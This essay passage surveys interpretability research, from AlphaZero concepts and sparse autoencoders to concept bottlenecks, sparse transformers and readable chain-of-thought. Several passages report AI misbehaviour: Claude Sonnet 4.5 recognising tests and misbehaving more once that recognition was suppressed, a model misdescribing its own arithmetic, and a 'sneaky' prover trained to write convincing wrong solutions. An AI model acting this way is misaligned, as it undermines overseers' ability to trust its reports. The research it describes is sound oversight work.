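Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people did not. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They took positions where AlphaZero's search had preferred one line of play to another, and looked for a set of weights v that scored the preferred line at least as high as the rejected one. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations for the two lines, the condition is v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻. Among all the sets that satisfied it, they chose the one whose weights had the smallest total size, to keep the concept simple.
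2. They compared the network's activations on AlphaZero's own games with those on human games, and kept only the concepts that contained something specific to AlphaZero's.
3. They tried to teach each concept to another AI system that did not already have it, by training that system on example positions. If it did not learn to choose the right moves, they discarded the concept.
4. They turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles.

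The third step guards against mistaking an accidental pattern in the activations for an idea. A set of weights can meet the condition in the first step by accident, but it is then unlikely to help a learner.

In one puzzle, most players would continue an attack on the king's side by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to the back row to regroup its pieces on the other side. Schut and colleagues found that the new concepts often combined familiar ideas in ways that broke traditional principles of play. They suggest that people learn to associate certain ideas with certain kinds of position, whereas AlphaZero never learned these associations.

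Four of the world's leading grandmasters tried the puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to examples of each concept, and then tried again. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often than before, and their comments suggested that they understood and appreciated its plans.

This is good evidence that an opaque program can contain knowledge that nobody put into it and that experts can learn. But there were only four players, and each was compared with their own earlier attempts, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with this type of puzzle.

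The grandmasters also learned from examples, without an explanation in words. Schut and colleagues chose them partly because such strong players can generalise from a handful of positions, so there was no need to invent a vocabulary. An ordinary supervisor could not count on doing the same. Learning a few of AlphaZero's good ideas also doesn't show a person where it goes wrong. Schut and colleagues mention other research suggesting that specially altered positions can mislead AlphaZero, and mastering the queen's retreat would not better prepare a player for these.

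### Finding features in a language model

Chess researchers can start with concepts that already have formulas, and can usually find out which move was best. People who study language models have neither advantage, because the models deal with almost any subject. The *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where Claude's developer Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, opens with the remark that "nobody really knows how they work internally."

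Probing works on language models much as it does on AlphaZero. A model processes text in short pieces called tokens and produces a long list of activations for each. To detect harmful requests, a researcher can collect examples of harmful and harmless ones, record the model's activations on them, and fit a formula that separates the two groups. The probe takes little enough computation to run while people are using the model. As with chess, the researcher has to decide in advance what to look for.

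A sparse dictionary offers a way to find concepts without such a list. The individual activations are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has activations, so each concept has to be a combination of many activations, which researchers treat as a direction. To find these directions, they train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list of activations x as a sum:

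x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, called a feature, and each f is the non-negative strength at which that feature is active. Training penalises the difference between x and the sum. It also penalises the total of all the strengths, which favours descriptions that use few features.

A dictionary for a model with just two activations might contain the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the activations are (1.2, 1.6), the first two directions can reproduce them with strengths of 1.2 and 1.6, a total of 2.8, while the third can reproduce them alone with a strength of 2. Training favours the third because its total strength is lower. If that direction tends to be active whenever the text mentions bridges, the researcher has found a plausible feature for bridges.

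The features come without names, so researchers read the passages that activate a feature most strongly, guess what they have in common, and test the guess by changing the feature's strength. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they turned it up far enough, the model described itself as the bridge. This shows that the feature affects the model's behavior, which a probe alone cannot show. But the label is still a person's summary of some examples, and the feature may also respond to things nobody checked.

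### From Dallas to Austin

A list of features shows which concepts are active, but not how the model gets from a question to an answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced these intermediate steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They trained a set of features to imitate the calculations inside the model's layers, which let them work out how much each active feature contributed to later ones. If a feature is active at strength 3 and its connection to another has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 1.5. The researchers drew a graph of these contributions, removed the weak ones and grouped features with similar meanings.

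One of their examples is a sentence that the model has to finish with the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answers "Austin", as it should. It might have memorised the connection between Dallas and Austin, or it might have worked out first that Dallas is in Texas. The graph contained this route:

1. The word "Dallas" activated features for Texas.
2. The words "capital" and "state" activated features that push the model towards naming a capital.
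3. Both groups contributed to features that push it towards the word "Austin".

There was also a weaker direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seemed to be using both methods at once.

The researchers then tested the graph by interfering with the original model. If the Texas features carry the name of the state, replacing them should change the answer. When the researchers replaced them with the California features from a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento." When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model stopped giving one. These tests are strong evidence that the explanation is faithful, at least for this sentence, because it correctly predicted how changes to the model's activity would affect the answer.

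Tracing can also show that a model's explanation of how it reached an answer is wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One estimated the approximate total, and the other worked out that the last digit was 5, because 6 and 9 make 15. Together these gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the standard school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

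Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases they had found only a small part of the mechanism. The imitation does not match the original model exactly, so the graphs include corrections that nobody can interpret. The method also takes as given which earlier words the model draws on at each step and does not explain why. Anthropic estimated that a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words.

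A quarter is impressive for networks that had seemed completely opaque a few years earlier, but much less so to a supervisor who has to account for a particular decision, because the method will probably not explain it. The work is also too slow for anyone who has to intervene within minutes.

Some mechanisms may not divide neatly into features. In October 2025 Anthropic published a study that found geometric structure in how a model performs a counting task. A quantity that changes smoothly, such as the number of characters so far in a line, can form a curve in the activations. A dictionary of separate features cuts the curve into pieces, which makes a fairly simple mechanism look complicated.

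### Translating activity into text

In December 2025 Anthropic presented a more direct approach called activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about their own activations. A researcher records the activations from one run of a model, feeds them into the oracle in place of words, and asks something like "What is the model trying to do?" Researchers train the oracle on many examples for which they already know the right answer.

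Using an oracle avoids several difficulties of the other methods. Nobody has to list concepts in advance or spend hours on a graph, and the answer comes in ordinary language. This seems close to what Michie wanted when he asked for systems that people could question. However, the oracle is another opaque network, so it can write a fluent but false account of what the activations mean, and a user can't tell that it's false by reading it.

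Researchers can test an oracle on a case where they know the answer. They can train a model not to reveal a secret word, then check whether the oracle can identify the word from the model's activations. Success in such tests is a reason to give weight to the oracle's output. But the researchers planted those secrets themselves, and an oracle that finds them could still miss something that arose unintentionally in training. When an oracle's output is surprising, the safest course is to look for other evidence, for example by changing the activations as the researchers did with Texas.

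### What the laboratories and their critics think

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027, through research that would work like a medical scan. In December 2026 the company's interpretability team chose a more modest aim. Jack Lindsey's "Interpretability team priorities update" reported that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that the team would concentrate on safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Translating a model's activity into text was proving feasible, and Anthropic was basing some of its working monitors on such tools, but the team did not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

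Google DeepMind had changed its approach earlier. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at the company tested whether sparse dictionaries helped to detect harmful requests. Probes that used the dictionary's features did worse than ordinary probes on kinds of request missing from their training data. The result was disappointing because finding features that make sense to people had taken considerable resources, and a much simpler method worked better.

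At the end of that year Neel Nanda, who leads the company's interpretability team, described its new direction in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team now preferred to work on safety problems in current models, where it could measure whether a method helped. One of his examples was Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, making its good behaviour in tests harder to trust. When researchers suppressed some of the activity associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. They learned this about their tests without a complete account of the model, and could not have learned it from the model's answers alone.

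*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets out what remained unsolved in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the actual calculations inside a network. Its contributors included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities, so the doubts about current methods come from the people who develop them as well as from outsiders.

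In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that mechanistic interpretability can succeed. They argue that large models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, and that nobody should expect to reduce one to a description short enough for a person to grasp. They would rather study broad patterns in a model's activity than individual mechanisms. Their objection is close to Michie's argument about the human window, because a complete description of a network with billions of weights might be correct and still be too long for anybody to follow.

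The Dallas example does not refute them, because people may be able to follow one short route through a network and still not understand the whole. But it shows that a person can sometimes understand the part that matters for a particular answer. Shapiro's trees and the 30,000 rules at Siemens offered the same kind of local understanding. Shapiro's trees, however, explained every verdict the program gave, while tracing explains about a quarter of the prompts researchers have tried.

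How serious this is depends on what a supervisor needs to know. Finding one faulty step may be enough to correct a wrong answer. But a partial account is much weaker evidence that a model will never sabotage its user's work, because a dangerous mechanism could be in the part nobody has explained. Nanda accepted this in an earlier essay, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), where he argued that interpretation was still worth having as one safeguard among several.

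The counterargument therefore succeeds against the strongest version of Michie's weaker claim. Experts have learned how to win the queen ending, found familiar ideas in AlphaZero and learned new ones from it, and traced how a language model produced some of its answers. But they still do not completely understand any large network. A dictionary of features is specific to the model it was made for, so researchers have to train and label another when a new model replaces it. Performance-only design gives developers no reason to make that work easier.

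## Training neural networks so that their workings can be read

A developer can also train a network to be readable, so that people have less to work out afterwards. One way is to make the network base every decision on concepts that people have named. Another is to remove most of the network's connections, so that people can follow the ones that remain.

### A layer of named concepts

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a neural network for grading knee X-rays into two stages. The first stage, g, takes an image x and estimates ten things that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint. The second stage, f, uses only those ten estimates to predict how severe the arthritis is. The whole prediction is

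ŷ = f(g(x)).

The layer of concepts is called a bottleneck because everything that reaches the second stage has to pass through it. The design resembles Shapiro's hierarchy for chess, except that nobody has to program a test for each concept. Radiologists only have to label enough X-rays for the network to learn what a bone spur looks like, without having to describe one in terms of grey dots.

Suppose f multiplies the estimate for narrowing by 0.6 and the estimate for spurs by 0.9, then adds the results. If the estimates are 2 and 1, the predicted grade is (0.6 × 2) + (0.9 × 1) = 2.1. A radiologist who sees that the "spur" is only a flaw in the image can change the 1 to 0, and the prediction falls to 1.2. An ordinary network has no single number for spurs that she could change.

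Koh and colleagues used 36,369 knee X-rays, graded from 0 to 3, and 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species. For the birds, the concepts were 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The researchers trained the two stages in three ways and compared the results with an ordinary network.

| Training method | Knee X-rays: root mean square error, in grades | Birds: wrong species (%) |
|---|---|---|
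| f learns from people's concept labels | 0.435 | 24.0 |
| f learns from the estimates of a finished g | 0.418 | 24.3 |
| f and g learn together | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5 |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays. On the birds, the best bottleneck version made 24 more mistakes per 1,000 photographs than the ordinary network, and the other two made at least 65 more.

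Someone also has to label the concepts in every training example. Radiologists had already done this for the X-rays, and one bottleneck model needed only about a quarter of the examples to match the ordinary network. A hospital without labelled X-rays would have to decide whether it is cheaper to label more concepts or to collect more X-rays.

Koh and colleagues also tried to extract the same concepts from ordinary networks with probes, the simple formulas that researchers used on AlphaZero. The probes got 9 per cent of the bird attributes wrong, against 3 per cent for the bottleneck models, and they were worse on the X-rays too. If people know in advance which concepts they want, it seems better to train a network to use them than to hope it learns them without being trained to.

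Another experiment tested whether the concepts help when conditions change. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs, pasted each species onto one kind of background for training, and swapped the backgrounds for the test. All the models did badly, but the bottleneck models misidentified between 48 and 50 per cent of the birds, compared with 62.7 per cent for the ordinary network. Many species share a wing colour, so the background was a weaker clue to wing colour than to species.

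### Correcting a concept

To test corrections like the radiologist's, Koh and colleagues replaced some of the network's estimates with the true values and let the second stage recalculate its output. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error on the X-rays from more than 0.4 to about 0.3.

This is a good result for human oversight, but the corrections came from the dataset's labels, not from radiologists working with the program. In the bird test, Koh and colleagues assumed that experts never misidentify an attribute. The experiments show how much correct interventions help, but not how often people would make them.

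The training method also matters. The version in which f learned from people's labels was slightly less accurate on its own, but it became the most accurate once all ten concepts were correct. Another version was trained with very little weight on getting the concepts right. Giving it the true concepts made its predictions slightly worse, so its second stage must have relied on something else in the estimates.

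The second stage can also be hard to read. For the X-rays, it was a small neural network rather than a weighted sum like the one in the example above. When Koh and colleagues tried a weighted sum, corrections helped less, and they did not know why. With the neural network, a radiologist could see the ten estimates and test how changing one affected the result, but she could not see how the network combined them.

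### Leakage

The estimates can contain more information than their names suggest. Suppose 100 patients all have a bone spur, and half have severe arthritis while the other half have mild arthritis. Every patient has the same spur label, so the label can't show which cases are severe. But if the network gives a spur score of 0.8 to the mild cases and 0.9 to the severe ones, the second stage can tell them apart. A radiologist would read both scores as "probably a spur" and miss the difference in severity.

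Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of it as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where C is the true concept, Ĉ is the network's score for it, Y is the answer, and I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In the example, the true label reveals 0 bits about severity and the score reveals 1 bit.

Leakage makes an explanation unfaithful in a way that is hard to notice. The spur score did affect the prediction, but through a hidden signal rather than the spur. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that leakage also undermines corrections. A radiologist who replaces a score of 0.9 with "yes" removes the hidden signal and may make the prediction worse.

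*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) attributes leakage to the use of graded scores. According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), rounding every score to yes or no weakens leakage but does not rule it out. A wrong "yes" can also carry information, and with 112 attributes, many such errors could help the final prediction.

Developers can at least test for leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test that shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The shuffled labels carry no information about the images, so a model that depended on them should do badly. If it still gets the answers right, it must be getting the information some other way. In these tests, an existing design called LF-CBM leaked strongly, while the paper's new design showed no sign of leakage.

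A developer may also deliberately let information bypass the bottleneck. If the list of concepts is incomplete, a direct connection from the image to the second stage can restore accuracy. But a radiologist who corrects the spur score then cannot be sure she has removed the spur's influence, because the same information may reach the second stage through the direct connection.

### A language model with 33,000 concepts

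Ten concepts may be enough to describe a knee, but nobody could list every concept needed for everything people discuss. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Guide Labs handled this problem when building Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. Software extracted more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents, and another model then used them to label over a trillion tokens of training text. In a pilot study, people rated how well names fitted groups of characteristic words. The software's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people.

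The concept layer sits just before the part of the model that chooses words. It rewrites the model's activations h as a sum of three parts:

h = k + u + ε.

The first part, k, combines the named concepts. The second, u, combines a larger set of concepts that the model learned without labels or names, and ε is the remainder. The final step only multiplies and adds, so each part's contribution to a word's score can be calculated exactly. This breakdown is part of the model's calculation, whereas a sparse dictionary gives an approximation.

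Madsen and colleagues report that the concept layer accounts for 0.876 of the model's output, but this figure includes the unnamed concepts. If the named concepts contributed 2 to a word's score, the unnamed ones 5 and the remainder 1, the measure would be (2 + 5)/8 = 0.875, although the named concepts supplied only a quarter of the total. Removing the remainder would automatically raise the measure to 1.0. The developers tried this on a smaller model, but it reduced the model's capability too much, so they kept the remainder.

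The breakdown also covers only the last step. It can show that a concept such as state elections raised a word's score, but not how the many earlier layers computed that elections were relevant. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that people can understand the whole model. To limit leakage, they also replaced the model's own concept estimates with the correct labels about half the time for much of the training, which made it harder for the estimates to acquire hidden meanings.

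Users can turn a concept up or down, as Anthropic did with the Golden Gate Bridge, but they don't have to search for the concept first. Another language model scored the results from 0 to 2 on how strongly the concept appeared and, separately, on the quality of the writing.

| Method | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in words, before extra training | 0.908 | 1.588 |
| Turning the concept up, before extra training | 1.072 | 0.972 |
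| Turning the concept up, after extra training | 1.247 | 1.064 |

Turning up a concept produces more of it in the text than asking for it does, but makes the text noticeably worse. Before the extra training, adjusting about a third of the concepts had no effect at any strength. A supervisor who wanted to suppress a dangerous subject would need to know whether it was one of these concepts.

### What the concept layer costs

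The layer makes up only about 4 per cent of Steerling's parameters. To measure how the layer affects capability, Madsen and colleagues compared the model with others of similar size. The first column below gives each model's average score on seven benchmarks before it was trained to follow instructions. The second gives its average after that training on six benchmarks, some of which differ from the first seven.

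| Model | Before instruction training (%) | After instruction training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling scored about 6 points below the average of the other five models at first, and about 12 points below after instruction training. Making the model readable does not explain the whole gap, because the other models used between 2 and 16 times as much computation, and Steerling's developers realised too late that they had trained it on too little mathematics and code.

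A fairer test compares models that differ only in the concept layer. Madsen and colleagues trained many such pairs of small models and found that those with the layer improved at least as quickly with more computation as those without it. They conclude that the layer imposes a small penalty that stays the same as models grow. This is encouraging, but the smallest models were at an unusual disadvantage, because the concept layer would make up about 89 per cent of a model with 10 million parameters. Larger models may seem to improve quickly partly because the layer is a smaller share of them. The estimates of how far prediction error could eventually fall are also very uncertain.

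Steerling is still the best evidence that a concept layer can work in a language model of useful size. However, it competes with small models from earlier years, which are far behind the strongest systems of late 2026. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, reports that models with built-in transparency typically do worse than opaque ones on large, complex tasks.

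### Removing most of the connections

A concept layer leaves the rest of the network as hard to follow as before. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the whole calculation easier to follow. They worked on transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models.

In an ordinary transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron connects to thousands of others and a concept can spread over many of them. Gao and colleagues forced most of the weights to be zero, which removes the corresponding connections. A concept in one neuron needs at least one connection in and one out, while a concept spread over four neurons needs at least four of each. When connections are scarce, training therefore tends to produce neurons with a single function, and unrelated calculations stop sharing parts.

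After each training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the others to zero. They started with an ordinary network and gradually raised the proportion of zeros. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

The models learned to continue Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with a choice between two continuations, and looked for the smallest part of the network that could do each task, which they call a circuit. They froze the rest of the network at its average activity to check that nothing else mattered.

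One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit works like this:

1. In an early layer, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive if the mark is double and negative if it is single.
2. In a later layer, the first neuron's signal lets the model find the opening mark. The model then copies the second neuron's value to the place where it has to choose the next token.
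3. A positive value makes a double mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single one more likely.

The complete diagram of this circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. The circuit could do the task almost perfectly with everything else frozen, and removing it from the full model badly damaged performance. This account is more complete than the one of how Claude reasons from Dallas to Austin, which relied on an imitation of Claude.

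### Finding an error by reading the circuit

Another task was to decide whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. The circuit estimates how deeply the lists are nested by averaging the number of opening brackets over all the tokens so far. Anyone who understands this can see that it might fail on long lists, because the average falls as tokens are added. In 10 tokens, one opening bracket averages 0.1 and two average 0.2. But two in 40 tokens average only 0.05, so the long nested list looks shallower than the short flat one.

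Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that very long lists would mislead the model. Such lists also misled ordinary networks of similar ability. The researchers found this mistake by understanding the model's method rather than by trying inputs at random, which is the kind of benefit Michie expected from readable programs.

But Gao and colleagues examined only three circuits this closely, and they chose tasks that looked simple. Each circuit took a researcher about a day. In the third, which keeps track of what type of data a variable holds, the concepts did not separate as neatly. Freezing the unused parts at their average values is also not the strictest test of whether an explanation is faithful, and they say their circuits would not fully pass a stricter one.

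### The price of sparsity

Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall performance. Making a model sparser without making it bigger gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better.

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation as an equally capable ordinary one, both to train and to run. One reason is that AI chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and they cannot easily skip the zeros scattered through a sparse model's weights. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits for block multiplication perform about 989 trillion operations a second, and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues think that sparse models of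 this type can never be as efficient as ordinary ones, and that nobody could feasibly build a leading system this way.

They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They hoped to build a series of readable models, up to the level of GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 language model), so that researchers could study them for patterns that also occur in stronger systems.

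Research in 2026 added to the evidence but did not remove these limits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary networks. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) used models with about 416 million weights to predict steps in computer-checked proofs. At most 90 per cent of those weights were zero, leaving at least about 42 million nonzero. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still described larger readable models as a challenge and their training as substantially more expensive than usual.

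A sparse model might also help people understand an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues trained pairs of models with "bridges" that translate the activity of one into the activity of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. If the method improves, a developer could keep the efficient ordinary model and use a sparse partner to study a narrow but important behavior, such as deception.

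### Other built-in constraints

*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) describes a transformer with a sparse dictionary effectively built in, so that its layers must express their activity through a large set of features. Earlier designs could not be scaled up because their learned dictionaries took too much memory, so this one uses a fixed mathematical rule instead. The resulting model is about the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and has what the paper calls a "modest interpretability tax". The features are part of the model's computation, but people still have to work out what each one means.

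Developers can also divide a network into modules. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) lists this among five principles for designing readable language models. A module that handled only one subject would be easier to study, and a developer could remove it if the subject was dangerous. Some large models already contain modules called "experts", only a few of which are active for each token, but developers use them mainly to save computation, and an expert need not handle any subject that people would recognise. An expert can also be as opaque as a whole network. Gao and colleagues note that nearly all the weights inside each one are still nonzero.

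### Who would pay for readability

Michie and Johnston hoped that cheaper computers would make transparency affordable. That is plausible for a concept layer that makes up 4 per cent of a model's parameters, but much less plausible for sparse networks. If the price of computation halved every two years, a sparse model that costs 100 to 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one would take about 13 to 20 years to become as cheap as the ordinary model is today. By then the ordinary model would also be 100 to 1,000 times cheaper, and a competitor could spend the savings on more capability.

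The most likely buyers of a readable model have a narrow task and an expert who must approve each result. A hospital that grades knee X-rays could use a concept bottleneck without losing accuracy, and its radiologists already know the concepts. By contrast, a company choosing a general assistant can measure a 12-point gap on benchmarks before it buys, but it sees the value of a readable model only when someone reads an explanation and catches a mistake.

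Guide Labs has accepted the loss of capability. It raised $9 million in seed funding (Chowdhry, 2025, *Guide Labs*), a tiny sum compared with what the leading laboratories spend. In June 2026, *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) presented the company's first product, which runs on Steerling-8B. The product was an invitation-only research preview, so it did not yet have a market price to compare with that of a more capable opaque model.

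## Keeping a model's written reasoning readable

A language model's chain of thought gives people something to read even without a concept layer or a sparse network, but it helps a supervisor only if it is both readable and faithful. It can also be used to test Michie's weaker claim. Developers often train language models by rewarding right answers, and if Michie was correct, the reasoning should become harder to understand when training rewards only the answer.

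Models write out their reasoning because it helps them solve problems. As Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, a model can do only a limited amount of calculation in one step. It therefore writes down an intermediate result and reads it back for the next step, much as a person does a hard sum on paper. On difficult problems, rewarding right answers should encourage a model to write something down, but people may not be able to understand it.

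### Rewarding only the answer

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried an unusually pure form of performance-only design. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company took a model that had already learned from large amounts of text and trained it on mathematics, programming and logic problems whose answers a computer could check. DeepSeek skipped the usual step of first showing the model worked solutions because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would hold the model back. Its only condition on the reasoning was that the model, called R1-Zero, put it between two markers before giving an answer.

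R1-Zero wrote 16 attempts at each question, and the training algorithm compared them. If attempt i gets reward rᵢ, its score is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards).

Suppose four of sixteen attempts are right and get 1, and the rest get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so each right attempt scores about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the text of the right attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. A garbled attempt with the right answer gets the same score as a clear one.

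This raised the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7 per cent. Without being rewarded for writing more or for checking its work, the model began to write hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning and to go back over its own steps, with a sudden increase in its use of the word "wait".

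But the reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. DeepSeek attributes the mixing to the original model, which had learned from text in several languages.

R1-Zero gives Michie some support, but its reasoning was still far easier to follow than Quinlan's chess tree or Thompson's table. DeepSeek's researchers could read a passage in which the model stopped and re-examined an equation. One likely reason its reasoning stayed this readable is that R1-Zero started from text written by people. The reward favored neither keeping that style nor abandoning it entirely.

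Other evidence is more favourable to performance-only training. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) studied the same kind of training, with rewards for answers that a computer can check, and argues that it can improve monitorability without extra effort. Monitorability is how well a person or program can detect properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. A model's reasoning can become easier to monitor even if its style gets worse.

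### A reward for staying in one language

DeepSeek wanted a model that people would enjoy using, so it trained another one, R1. It began with thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of R1's reasoning, some of these examples came from R1-Zero, after people had filtered and corrected them. DeepSeek then trained the model by reward again, and added a language-consistency reward:

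language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought.

If a chain of thought for an English question has 200 words and 180 of them are English, its language score is 180/200 = 0.9. DeepSeek added this score directly to the rest of the reward. If a right answer is worth 1, this chain gets 1.9 in total when its answer is right. A chain entirely in English gets 2 with a right answer and 1 with a wrong one. Staying in English therefore raises the reward, but a right answer with some non-English words still scores higher than a wrong answer entirely in English.

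DeepSeek tested the model with and without the language reward and found that the reward slightly reduced performance. It kept the reward anyway because people prefer reasoning they can read. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the finished R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the AIME. R1 did a little better than R1-Zero despite the language reward, but it also had the worked examples and other extra training, so comparing the two models doesn't show how much the reward reduced performance.

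This is a simple improvement, but it only measures something a computer can easily count. Meaningless English would earn the full language reward. The formula also gives R1 no incentive to leave anything out, since an admission of cheating in English earns as much as any other English sentence.

### Solutions that people can check in 45 seconds

Michie's claim is about what people can understand, which a count of English words can't measure. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested people's understanding directly at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for right answers. At different points in the training, they showed its solutions to paid contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge whether each was correct.

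Before this training began, the contractors could reliably tell right solutions from wrong ones. As the training continued, they became slower and less accurate. The model had started solving each problem in several ways, which made its solutions longer. Later, much of the text was unintelligible, although the answers were still right. The contractors' accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where a supervisor's check is most valuable.

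This is stronger evidence for Michie's view than R1-Zero is, because Kirchner and colleagues measured how well people could use what the model wrote. But 45 seconds is short, and an expert with more time might have understood more of the solutions. The experiment shows that performance-only training makes reasoning harder to check quickly, but it doesn't show that experts could not understand it.

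Kirchner and colleagues then tried to keep the solutions readable by training the model against a weaker one. The stronger model, the prover, writes solutions. The weaker model, the verifier, scores how convincing they are. Ideally the prover's solutions are always right and the verifier accepts them all, a property called completeness. The verifier should also reject every wrong solution that a similar prover could write to fool it, which is soundness. Neural networks achieve neither perfectly, so the researchers aimed to get closer to both over several rounds:

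1. They trained the verifier on right and wrong solutions to problems with known answers.
2. They told the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky", at random. They rewarded it for convincing right solutions when it was helpful and for convincing wrong ones when it was sneaky.
3. They added solutions from this new prover to the verifier's training data and began another round.

The sneaky role stops the prover from learning a style that merely sounds good. If confident phrases alone earned a high score from the verifier, the sneaky prover would use them in wrong solutions, and the next verifier would learn to ignore them.

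The reward that worked best compares each solution's score with the average for that problem. If the solution scores 0.5 above the average, the reward is as follows:

| Solution | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 0.5 above average | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Wrong, 0.5 above average | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right or wrong, below average | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, a correct but unconvincing solution gets −1, lower than the −0.5 for a wrong but fairly convincing one. This seems perverse and departs from the theory behind the method. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went less well. They suspected that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to recognise mistakes.

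After several rounds, the helpful prover was more accurate. The contractors could also judge its solutions more quickly and correctly, even though no person had taken part in the training. Apparently, what helps a small model check a solution also helps people.

| Model | Accuracy on the problems | How well contractors could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Lowest | Well |
| Trained for right answers only | Highest | Poorly |
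| Trained against the verifier | In between | About as well as before training |

Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a "legibility tax". It resembles the sacrifice Michie and Johnston asked for, but cheaper hardware might not make up for it.

### How weak the checker should be

The method depends on how much weaker the verifier is than the prover. The main verifier's initial training used a thousandth as much computation as the prover's, and verifiers with up to about a sixtieth gave similar results. With only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover was weak and hard to follow. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover performed well, but its solutions were again hard for people to check.

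Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better settings would fix these failures, but they offer three plausible explanations. A verifier that is too weak may be unable to check even a clear solution. A verifier very similar to the prover makes mistakes that the prover can easily predict. A very capable verifier might understand solutions that people cannot, so training would push the prover less toward clarity.

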